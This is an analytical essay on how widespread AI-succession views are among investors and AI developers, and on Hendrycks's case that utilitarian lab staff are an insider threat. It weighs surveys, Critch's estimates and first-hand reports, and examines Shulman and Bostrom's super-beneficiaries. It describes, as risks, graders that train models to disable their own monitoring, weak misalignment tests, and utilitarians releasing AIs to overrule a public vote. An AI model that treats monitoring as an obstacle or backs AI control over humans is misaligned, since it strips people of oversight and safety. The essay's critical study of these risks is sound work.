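Torres suspects that such denials are marketing, and e/acc's own newsletter gives some grounds for this. It lists human flourishing as a core value in one issue, but in another describes the ideology as one that "isn't human-centric" so long as consciousness flourishes. This inconsistency is evidence against its writers, but much weaker evidence against Andreessen. The 50 billion people he envisions are central to his argument because he thinks a larger population produces more ideas and so more technology. Neither investor endorses human replacement in the statements discussed here. A critic can still object that racing ahead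 might kill everyone, but that objection is about risk rather than support for succession.

Andreessen has a much larger interest in a frontier lab than Verdon does. In March 2026 Andreessen Horowitz agreed to co-lead a roughly $10 billion portion of OpenAI's funding round with Abu Dhabi's MGX and three other firms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). The full round totalled $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If Andreessen Horowitz had supplied all $10 billion, it would have bought about 1.2% of the company. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together promised $110 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Tan's investment in Extropic gives him no say at any frontier lab.

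### Mechanize

Mechanize is a small company that builds training environments used directly in making AI models. These environments are simulated tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, that a model attempts during post-training and a grading program scores. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) quotes one of the company's founders, Tamay Besiroglu, telling the New York Times that the aim is "to fully automate work" as fast as possible. This aim is not a wish to replace humanity, since plenty of people live well without a job, but achieving it would remove one economic reason for keeping people alive.

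Another founder, Matthew Barnett, has written at length about AI taking over from humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that even AIs that do not share their makers' goals will probably be conscious and have recognisably human moral concepts. He is "pretty happy" to bring such AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with children whose values differ from their own. He thinks preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

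This resembles successionism, and at least one critic on the forum read it that way. By his own account, Barnett accepts sharing control with AI but rejects human extinction. He replied that the death of every human would be a devastating tragedy and that he does not want AI to replace him or anyone else by force. He denies only that extinction would destroy all future value, because a civilisation of AIs could carry on.

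Barnett's view still changes how much risk seems worth taking. Suppose faster development raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. About 60 million people die every year, so if faster development also meant that medicine preventing three-quarters of those deaths arrived two years sooner, it would save 90 million lives, more than the expected loss. Someone who also counts a trillion future humans would expect to lose about ten billion lives and would reject the risk. Barnett largely leaves those future humans out, partly because he thinks AIs could live valuable lives in their place. An executive who reasoned this way could approve a risky release while sincerely wanting everyone to survive.

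Barnett doesn't approve releases, though, and Mechanize's influence depends on its customers. The physicist Stephen Hsu posted a job advertisement for friends at the company on the page for his podcast episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He writes that its customers "include the top AI labs" and credits it with a part in the recent breakthrough in AI coding. The advertisement doesn't name any lab and may well flatter the company, but a company that sells training environments has few other potential customers.

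A supplier could in principle steer a model by writing a grader that rewards the wrong behaviour. A coding task might give full marks to a program that works but switches off its own monitoring, and a model trained on thousands of such tasks could learn to treat monitoring as an obstacle. But the lab's engineers can read the grader before using it, and they mix one supplier's tasks with many others. The same advertisement offers $500,000 a year for an engineer to build tests for misaligned behaviour. A careless or hostile supplier might do more damage through these tests, because a lab that relied on a weak one could release a dangerous model believing it to be safe. Labs therefore have a reason to write some of their own tests, whoever the supplier is. There is no sign that Mechanize has tampered with anything, and the salary suggests that customers will pay well for tests that find problems.

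### What an investor can steer

Verdon told Fridman that a start-up founder has no bosses except the investors. His own investors at Extropic had just asked him what he was going to do, after reporters who were about to reveal his identity contacted them. When a young company needs more funding, a few investors can ask for a board seat, a new chief executive or a veto over a sale. A frontier lab that many rich investors want to fund can refuse most of these demands.

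The share structure Anthropic set out when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026 gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. One special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold this share through a company of their own, so they can give away most of their wealth, as each has pledged to do, without losing the vote.

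A fund manager who wants AI to succeed humanity could buy shares carrying a fifth of the votes that Anthropic's founders do not hold. This would be very expensive at Anthropic's price and would give the fund about 10% of the total vote. If the manager proposed closing the team that works on shutting down models, the founders could defeat the motion by themselves. Even if the fund bought all the shares the founders do not own, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The manager also could not choose most of the directors.

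The fund would do no better in a vote at xAI, because Musk controls the company, but its manager would have to persuade only him. At Anthropic the manager would have to win over enough of the seven founders and then deal with a board whose majority was chosen by the trust. But the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, after which outside shareholders would have far more influence, and the trust's powers can be amended. Because the structure shuts out nearly all outside investors, it would also shut out those who wanted to stop a founder with dangerous ideas.

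Investors have more influence before a lab is strong enough to turn them away, when their money helps decide which labs exist. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round. His interests are opposite to Verdon's. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that his fund also supports a London start-up that searches for mathematical proofs that software follows its safety rules. A successionist who invested the same amount at the same stage could have helped start a very different lab.

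Later investors can still attach conditions. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Such a condition gives the lab a strong reason to hurry, and an investor can set one without having any view on AI succession.

### Politics and hiring fashion

Shareholder votes give investors little influence over a lab, so they may plausibly have more through politics and through their effect on who wants to work there. A law can bind every lab at once, whereas a 1% stake gives little influence over even one.

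Andreessen's manifesto is partly political. It claims that a campaign against technology has run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Verdon's political positions are more specific. Fridman read him proposals from a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. Verdon opposed requiring companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, arguing that companies would spend whatever reliability required. He expected independent auditors to appear because customers would want them, and he agreed that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does.

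Those arguments rely on customers to punish bad products, which works tolerably well when a chatbot gives wrong answers but fails when an accident kills the customers. Governments that followed Verdon's advice would leave each lab's safety budget to its executives, and an executive who didn't mind human extinction would face fewer constraints. It is much harder to show that governments have taken his advice. The Commerce Department is prepared to fund Extropic, but it cites supply chains and energy use as its reasons, as it does for the six other companies in the same announcement.

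Fashion may influence frontier AI development because so few people can build frontier AI. Qureshi, summarising an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a guest's view that the personal beliefs of this small group therefore carry unusual weight. The guest says that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, and that people there admire those who found something disruptive, such as Mechanize. A young engineer who absorbed these attitudes might avoid safety work or keep quiet about a worrying test result. Verdon believes that many AI executives "really cared" what his community thought of their decisions.

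He is not a neutral judge of his own importance, and the guest's account is one observer's impression. Fashions also pass, as e/acc's decline by 2026 shows. If investors have made caution unfashionable, the most likely result is that people at a lab will rush, with most of them expecting to live to enjoy what they build.

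## How common the view is among AI developers

Nobody has counted the people at frontier labs who accept or favour AI succession. The best-known percentages come from Andrew Critch, who based them on conversations with colleagues. His definition is broad and includes anyone who accepts human extinction.

### Critch's estimates

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch wrote that a surprising number of people he had met seemed okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He estimated that they made up more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%. He drew on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that "humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and should be replaced by AI".

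If Critch talked to 300 people, his range of 1% to 10% would be 3 to 30 of them. Three people are hardly "many", so what he heard was probably nearer the top of the range, and he may have set the bottom low in case his colleagues were unusual. He also uses 1% to 10% for a different group, the share of all humans who he expects will willingly tolerate an economy that stops serving people. The repetition suggests that he meant a small but not negligible minority and had not kept a tally.

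In September 2026 an essay in AI Frontiers attributed a more detailed breakdown to Critch. In this breakdown, roughly one in ten AI professionals could accept human extinction on moral grounds, because they expect AI to be better than people and to improve the universe by replacing them. About 5% think AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should "just go extinct like almost all species eventually do". The essay gives no date, sample or method for either figure. Both are second-hand reports of one man's opinion, and it is unclear whether he had gathered new evidence since 2024.

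The two estimates are consistent only if the groups in the breakdown overlap almost completely. If everyone in the 5% also holds the moral view, the total is 10%, the top of the 2024 range. If nobody holds both, the total is 15%. The 2024 range also covers other motives, such as selfishness, which would push the total higher. Critch may have come to think the view is more common, or he may count more people as "AI professionals" than as "AI developers". He may well not have expected anyone to add the numbers up. The 2024 range is the better estimate to use, because he at least explained where it came from.

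Estimates based on conversations depend heavily on who takes part. Critch has worked on the danger of AI for more than a decade, and a developer with strong opinions about humanity's replacement has more reason to discuss them with him than one who works on data loading. Suppose that 5% of developers accept extinction and that they are three times as likely as the others to discuss it with him. They would then make up about 14% of the people he heard from. Secrecy would lower his estimate, because Critch is plainly against human extinction and some people who accept it would not tell him so.

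Critch also had to judge what people meant. Many people say in frustration that humanity doesn't deserve to survive, but would be horrified by an actual plan to end it. He may also have remembered shocking remarks more readily than dull ones, especially since he expects people with this attitude to help cause extinction. None of this makes it likely that he imagined the conversations. Although his testimony is good evidence that some AI developers hold the view, it is a poor basis for estimating how many do.

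Selection effects can be large enough to matter here. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% band. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%, a roughly tenfold gap that is as wide as Critch's entire range. Differences in wording and the two years between the surveys explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

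Other writers have described the view as common without giving a number. Truthdig quotes a 2023 academic paper that called the sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers and technology leaders, which could mean 3% or 30%.

### What surveys have asked

The 2023 figure of 5% comes from the largest survey of AI researchers' expectations, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in journals. Each received one of three questions about the worst outcomes. The most general was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The 1,321 people who answered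 the general question gave a mean of 16.2%, well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

All three questions are about likelihood, so a researcher who dreads extinction and one who welcomes it could both answer 5%. The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't distinguish people who expect everyone to die from those who expect AI to run a world in which humans live comfortably.

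Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts asked how good or bad the long-run effect of advanced AI would be for humanity, and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad effect. Most people would agree, but the example assumes an answer to the question that separates successionists from everyone else. AI Impacts also asked whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, and respondents disagreed. Someone who thinks the universe would be better off with AI in humanity's place could answer the question about speed honestly without revealing that view.

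The survey has critics even as a measure of likelihood. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to take part because many assumed the perspective of people worried about extinction. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspected that the people who answer such emails are more junior or keener to be heard. Katja Grace, who led the work, replied that it was worth finding out whether researchers were concerned, and that at least one survey should cover the question. A survey about succession would have similar problems, probably more severe ones, because people with an unusual opinion might be especially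 eager to answer or especially careful not to.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that comes closer to measuring people's values. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies, only 18 of them from people working in industry. Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short passage about AI. None of the statements was about whether AI replacing humans would be welcome.

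The survey statement closest to successionism was that some AIs, now or in future, may be moral patients whose welfare people should care about. Of the respondents, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. A successionist who hopes for happy machines would presumably agree, but agreement doesn't reliably identify successionists. AI safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, while industry respondents averaged 3.21. The safety researchers were also the group least inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. There were only about ten of them, but their answers show that a person can think AI systems might matter morally and still be very worried about what those systems will do to humans.

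How fast someone wants AI is an even worse guide to whether they favour AI succession. Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of all respondents, 23% chose as fast as possible. Among those in industry 36% did, but that group was so small that this was only a handful of people. The respondents who wanted it sooner tended to regard AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that people could switch off, so it is very unlikely that they were hoping for a worthy successor to humanity.

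Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers in which 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and four in ten did not. Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to favour speed. A preference for speed doesn't show that a researcher favours AI succession, because someone who wants new cancer drugs sooner also has reason to want fast development.

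People who don't worry about extinction would not necessarily accept it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?". About 3% named existential risk, with similar shares in universities and industry. A larger group mentioned controlling or aligning advanced AI, and many more worried about how people would use AI once it left the laboratory. Because the question asked only what worried people most, those who didn't mention extinction could still object to it.

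Field's preparation for the survey provides a little indirect evidence. Field based the nine statements on the most common objections in transcripts of 42 interviews, in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had put the standard arguments about AI risk to AI experts. The objection that extinction would be fine was not near the top of the list, where it should have been if many experts had raised it. But Gates conducted the interviews around March 2022, before ChatGPT and e/acc, and the experts might have kept that answer to themselves when talking to a stranger on the record.

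Surveys of the public don't measure support for AI succession either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans whether anyone should develop AI that matches human experts or is more capable than any human. A majority said expert-level AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Public First, a polling company, found that 23% of Americans think trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea, and that 44% had not known leading labs were trying to create one. A person could support building a superintelligence to cure diseases, so the 23% can't be counted as people who want it to take over.

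One survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, included a question about digital minds. According to a commenter under *A reflection on the posts I have written*, people who rated AI risk a near-top priority answered much like the whole sample, and those who gave it a lower priority were less likely to agree with the item. Someone could agree that digital minds have value without thinking they should replace human ones, and effective altruists are not a sample of AI developers.

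No published survey appears to have asked AI developers or the public whether it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. A survey of 300 randomly chosen lab employees would be large enough to tell whether 1% or 10% agree, since about three would say yes at the lower rate and about thirty at the higher. It would be harder to get a random group of employees to respond, and to respond honestly. In any survey, a few people misread a question or choose the most outrageous answer for fun, and if 3% do so, they will outnumber the 1% who mean it.

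Pollsters can estimate how many people hold an opinion they would rather hide. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. No one has to reveal whether they hold the sensitive opinion, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share who do. But even with a thousand people in each half, the estimate would typically be off by four or five percentage points, which is too much to detect a 1% minority or measure a 10% one accurately.

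The wording of the question would matter as much as the method. Asked "Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?", respondents could picture childless people dying peacefully over three centuries, or a massacre. The question would also have to distinguish extinction from a handover to AI, or people who want everyone to survive could be counted as supporting extinction.

### What the percentages would mean for a team

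Many teams can include a successionist even if only a small share of the workforce holds the view. If 1% of developers hold it, the chance that nobody on a team of 20 does is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one person does. The table gives the same calculation for other groups. Its 15% column uses the total from the later breakdown, assuming the two groups in that breakdown do not overlap.

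| Size of group | Chance of at least one, at 1% | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (a leadership group) | 5% | 41% | 56% |
| 20 (a team) | 18% | 88% | 96% |
| 100 (a department) | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If 10% of developers held the view, nearly every team would have a member who held it, but few leadership groups would have a majority who did. In a leadership group of five, the chance that at least three people held the view, enough to win a vote, would be a little under 1%. If 1% of developers held it, that chance would be about one in 100,000.

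Those figures are based on the assumption that each person's view is independent of everyone else's, but people recommend their friends for jobs and move to teams whose outlook they like. The view may also spread among colleagues, since a researcher who often hears it from someone she admires is more likely to adopt it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit examines why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true.

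Clustering makes it less likely that any given team has a successionist and more likely that some team has many. If a lab had 2,000 technical staff in 100 teams of 20, and 10% of them would accept human extinction, there would be 200 such people. Spread at random, they would be in about 88 of the teams, usually as one or two people among colleagues who disagreed. If they all worked together, they would fill ten teams and be absent from the other 90. Nobody in those ten teams would object to a plan on the grounds that people should survive. The same applies to a leadership group whose members chose one another, so 41% probably overstates the chance that it includes a successionist, and 1% may understate the chance that successionists form its majority.

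The calculation also assumes that the view is equally common at every rank and in every company. Critch's range covers AI developers in general, including people at universities and small firms who have no say in a frontier model. Successionists might be more common at frontier labs, since people who want a superintelligent successor would naturally want to work where one is being built. Or they might be less common, because most labs describe their purpose as benefiting humanity and recruit people who find that appealing. The view could also be more or less common among senior staff than junior staff. No survey has measured any of these differences, so the table is best read as showing how much the result depends on whether the true rate is nearer 1% or 10%.

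### First-hand reports

Journalists and other visitors have met people who hold the view, including some who work at frontier labs. The largest gathering they describe is Dan Faggella's symposium on a worthy successor, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel, who attended for Vox, reported that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with staff of think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. The event was invitation-only, and its rules kept the lab employees anonymous. Faggella had held another such symposium in San Francisco earlier that year.

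Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, the organiser, called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". This was Faggella's impression of his guests, and he had reason to flatter them. But he had chosen whom to invite, and Samuel heard loud applause for Faggella's talk, so it seems likely that many in the audience were at least sympathetic to AI succession.

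Attendance proves little about any one person's views. Carson went and disagreed, and Samuel went to report on it. A lab employee might have gone because a friend was speaking, or because a company that trains AI ought to know what people there are saying. The researcher from a major AI company who told Samuel over drinks that he was okay with humans not surviving is much better evidence, because he stated the view himself. But he is only one person, and the rules prevent outsiders from checking what job he does or asking him whether he meant it.

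Samuel concluded that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. The guest list supports a weaker conclusion, that the view has reached people inside several frontier labs. To estimate from attendance what percentage of lab employees hold it, one would need to know how many employees came, how many agreed with it and how many others would have come if Faggella had invited them. If thirty people from labs with 5,000 staff between them had attended, and all of them had wanted AI to take over, they would have been 0.6% of the staff. It would still be unclear whether many, or any, of the staff who did not attend agreed.

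Press coverage also tends to favour the outspoken. A Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025 called people untroubled by the prospect of AI defeating humanity "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Its author first came across such views in a repost on X of something Richard Sutton had written, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Faggella also features in the essay, and Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes his remark that the eternal home of moral value will not be "opposable thumbs". Both men are easy to find because they want to be heard, whereas an engineer who shared their opinion but did not want an audience would not appear in such an essay.

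Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on Silicon Valley's AI subcultures, has tried to reach those quieter people. In the interview Qureshi conducted for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, she described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She asked them what they thought AI would do to the world, and what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea what to advise, and most thought there would be few jobs left for such a person. They were continuing their work anyway, for reasons that included optimism about humanity, a belief that nobody could stop the technology and a wish to secure their own future.

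The remarks about succession that troubled Sun came from casual conversations with prominent people in the AI world, and she does not say whether they worked at labs. At a workshop, one man said that everybody else there was worried about what would happen to humans after AI surpassed them, but he was worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant humans. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving than people and wanted a future world more for them. Another man, on a walk with Sun, imagined people who had no power left but were happy enough in virtual-reality headsets. He told her he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

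The first man wants AI in charge, and he would count as a successionist if he also accepted that humans might die out, but Sun does not report his opinion on that. The second may only have found the AIs a more interesting subject, which does not imply that he wants them to replace humans. Qureshi's summary calls such views "successionist-lite", and the qualification seems right. Sun does not think they are common within the labs or held by a majority there. She has heard enough lab researchers speak privately for her judgement to carry some weight, but they are not a random sample, since they are friends and acquaintances of a journalist who writes about AI's social effects.

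Teslo came to a similar view in November 2026. Most people she met wanted humanity to survive. She had overheard some who would not mind humanity vanishing as long as its replacement was an improvement, but she does not say who they were or where they worked. The unnamed lab employee who told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome belongs with the majority. He did not think anyone could stop superintelligence, and he saw no alternative to AI rule once it existed. Being resigned to AI rule might make him less determined to oppose a colleague who wanted it, but it is not evidence that he wants it too.

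Teslo's impression that successionism is uncommon is compatible with all of Critch's range, since a view held by 10% of people is also uncommon. The two remarks she overheard might narrow the range slightly. If she had heard thirty people's opinions on the subject, the chance that two or more of them would accept extinction would be about 4% at a rate of 1%, and about 82% at a rate of 10%. The two remarks would then favour the higher rate, at least among the people she spends time with. But in a city where humanity's end is a normal topic at parties, she may have heard two hundred people's opinions, and then two such remarks would be unsurprising even at 1%.

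Many people at the labs may have no settled view. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Canadian parliamentarians that he had asked engineers at an AI company what they would do once they had succeeded and no longer had jobs. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, some expected to spend the day clicking "accept suggestion" and others looked forward to a much-needed holiday. "No one has really thought this through," he said. A pollster could not fairly count such engineers as for or against AI succession, and their answers might well depend on which colleague raised the question first.

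## The argument that utilitarian staff are an insider threat

Someone at a frontier lab could put humanity at risk for the sake of AI without wanting AI to replace humanity. *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that total utilitarianism, a moral theory popular at the labs, could lead people to do this. On this theory, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever experiences it.

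The essay is by Dan Hendrycks, the safety researcher whose argument about natural selection Lex Fridman put to Verdon. His AI Frontiers author page, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists the essay and identifies him as the publication's editor-in-chief and the director of the Center for AI Safety, which funds the publication. He has also worked for xAI, a rival of the labs he criticises, though an older TIME profile, *Dan Hendrycks*, reports that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity.

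His argument has five steps:

1. Total utilitarianism counts equal amounts of wellbeing equally, whether a human, a shrimp or an AI experiences them.
2. AIs may become sentient, and could then get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources.
3. The theory can therefore favour giving the world's resources to AIs, even if humans die out.
4. Many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way.
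5. Their influence over AI development is therefore an insider threat, and the government should block it.

Hendrycks mostly points out that the consequences of the impartiality in step 1 appal people, and does little to show that impartiality is mistaken. One effective altruist replied, in the online discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked too. The example shows that an unpopular conclusion can be right, but it gives no reason to think this one is.

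### Super-beneficiaries

Hendrycks relies on Shulman and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, for the claim that AIs could get more out of resources than humans do. Their 2020 paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines a super-beneficiary as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

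Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. A computer can copy a digital mind as soon as hardware is available, and it might run that mind thousands of times faster than a brain, giving it many years of experience in a single year. Digital minds could also need less energy than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for every month of human life.

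Their pleasures might also be stronger, because engineers would not have to copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure found in animals. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so evolution would have favoured making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the 2020 paper conflates two ways of outweighing humans. Its definition concerns how much one individual gains from resources, but easy copying only increases the number of individuals. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being and need not care about the difference. It matters to people who would refuse to sacrifice anyone to a single utility monster but would be moved by the needs of a million hungry strangers.

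If super-beneficiaries already existed, Shulman and Bostrom write, a "simple utilitarian perspective" would have us give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". That supports step 3. But they present it as the upshot of a simple theory that everyone obeys perfectly, and they go on to compare three policies:

| Policy | Humans' share of resources | Super-beneficiaries' share | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
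|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | No figure | The best option |
| B | 0% | 100% | The best option | No figure |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of B | Perhaps 90% or more of A |

The utilitarian figure follows if wellbeing rises in proportion to resources. The human figure depends on how rich a civilisation with digital minds would be. If it had a trillion times humanity's present resources, 0.01% of that would be 100 million times what humanity has now.

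The paper gives no derivation for its estimate that policy C "may" be 90% as good as policy A. If every tenfold increase in wealth added the same amount to human wellbeing, C would bring only two-thirds of A's gain, because A would bring twelve such increases and C eight. For C to reach 90%, the benefit of extra wealth would have to shrink faster than that. It probably would, since it is hard to think what anyone would do with a second 100 million fortunes.

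Hendrycks reports the division accurately and acknowledges that the paper does not propose leaving humans with nothing. He calls the human share a terrarium and concludes that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs "would almost certainly choose AIs". Shulman and Bostrom do not say that. They want to make A and B less likely and C more likely, and end by hoping for super-beneficiaries alongside a flourishing human population.

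A terrarium larger than everything humans now own doesn't sound so bad, but the humans in it would depend on the lasting goodwill of minds that vastly outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom themselves think such a future is easier to describe than to keep stable.

One of their reasons for C is moral uncertainty, which is also an objection to step 3. A person who thinks total utilitarianism is probably right may still be wrong, and nobody could undo human extinction. They find it more plausible that such a person should set something aside for humans, even while believing that AIs would make better use of it. They also acknowledge that some ways of handling uncertainty imply the reverse. If the possible gain from super-beneficiaries is enormous, even a small credence in the theory can outweigh every other consideration, so moral uncertainty protects humans only if people reject that way of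 reasoning.

### When a utilitarian would gamble

Hendrycks's more serious charge is that utilitarians might risk human extinction even if they don't want it to happen. Whether utilitarianism supports taking that risk depends on what would happen if they refused.

Suppose a total utilitarian values policy B at 10,000 points. C is then worth 9,999. Seizing the humans' last 0.01% would gain one point, so it would be worth trying only if the chance of ruining everything were below one in 10,000. Fighting all of humanity is surely riskier than that, so a utilitarian who could have C should leave the humans alone.

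The calculation changes if the only alternative is A. If digital minds got a thousand times as much wellbeing as humans from each unit of resources, A would be worth 10 points. A gamble with a 1% chance of B and a 99% chance of killing everyone, AIs included, would average 100 points. Under the theory, the gamble would be better than guaranteed human survival.

Hendrycks describes a similar situation in which the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge of society. Some utilitarians think this would lock in a much worse future, and they release AIs that can overrule the vote. They don't intend anyone to die, but they can't guarantee that nobody will die.

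A participant in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* pointed out that utilitarians may doubt that AIs will have any wellbeing. This is an objection to step 2, but even at a 10% chance of sentience, B would be worth 1,000 points on average and the gamble would be worth 10, as much as guaranteed human survival. The same participant raised a better objection, that AIs might have negative wellbeing. If they were as likely to be miserable as happy, filling the universe with them would be worth nothing on average, and a utilitarian would prefer guaranteed human survival.

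Another objection from the same discussion, this one to step 3, is that an unaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals and would not maximise anyone's wellbeing. Successionists who want happy AIs would therefore have to solve alignment too. Someone replied that an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed and wipe out humanity in the process. That could happen, but a developer would first have to give the AI that goal reliably, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to learn how to do.

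*The standard case for delaying AI* and Barnett both give a stronger reply, which is that a civilisation of AIs could carry on without humans. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AIs would probably have good lives has much less reason to wait for alignment. Nobody knows how likely that is, and a utilitarian would want to find out before risking the long-term future on it. For now, most versions of utilitarianism seem to recommend the same cautious research as someone who simply wanted humans to survive. Their recommendations could differ once people can reliably choose an AI's goals.

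### What the accused have said

Step 4 needs evidence about real people. Hendrycks writes that many engineers and philosophers who shape AI models' values "have roots in Effective Altruism". He adds that effective altruists have preferentially hired fellow utilitarians and now lead alignment work at OpenAI and DeepMind. He names a few people at Anthropic because of their connections to the movement and its founders, but quotes none of them on utilitarianism or extinction. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction.

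Hendrycks's only numbers are Critch's second-hand estimates, which have no stated method. The two people he quotes on handing control to AI have worked at Forethought, a think tank. One of them, Tom Davidson, wrote that rule by a human might be worse than rule by AI, but Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator.

The other, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for giving control to "philosophically reflective AIs". In a July 2026 guest post for 80,000 Hours, he called the danger that misaligned AI might destroy humanity "certainly a serious risk", though not the only one worth attention (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). When a post of his about insects caused an uproar that September, he added a note asking readers not to take it as what utilitarians think, because its view was a minority one even among them (reproduced in Smith, 2026,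 *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*). Adelstein's views are weak evidence of what lab employees believe.

Past involvement in effective altruism doesn't show what someone believes now. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Some of them may have given up the philosophy as well as the name, but others may still hold it.

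Even sincere utilitarians seldom follow the theory to all its conclusions. Smith, an economist, says he learned utilitarianism "from day 1" of his training, but that in practice people use it selectively and ignore the cases where it gives strange answers. Economists learn to add up wellbeing, and this does not seem to make them willing to risk extinction.

Effective altruists also spend a lot of money trying to prevent catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Hendrycks's partial answer is that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. A future of blissful AIs without people would be an hx-risk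 but hardly an x-risk.

A donor who says he opposes existential risk has therefore not quite said that he wants humans to survive. But alignment research reduces the danger to humans whatever the donor's reasons, and it's hard to believe that the people who fund it are indifferent to everyone's death. Their funding is better evidence of what they are doing now than of what they would do if aligned AI and human control ever conflicted.

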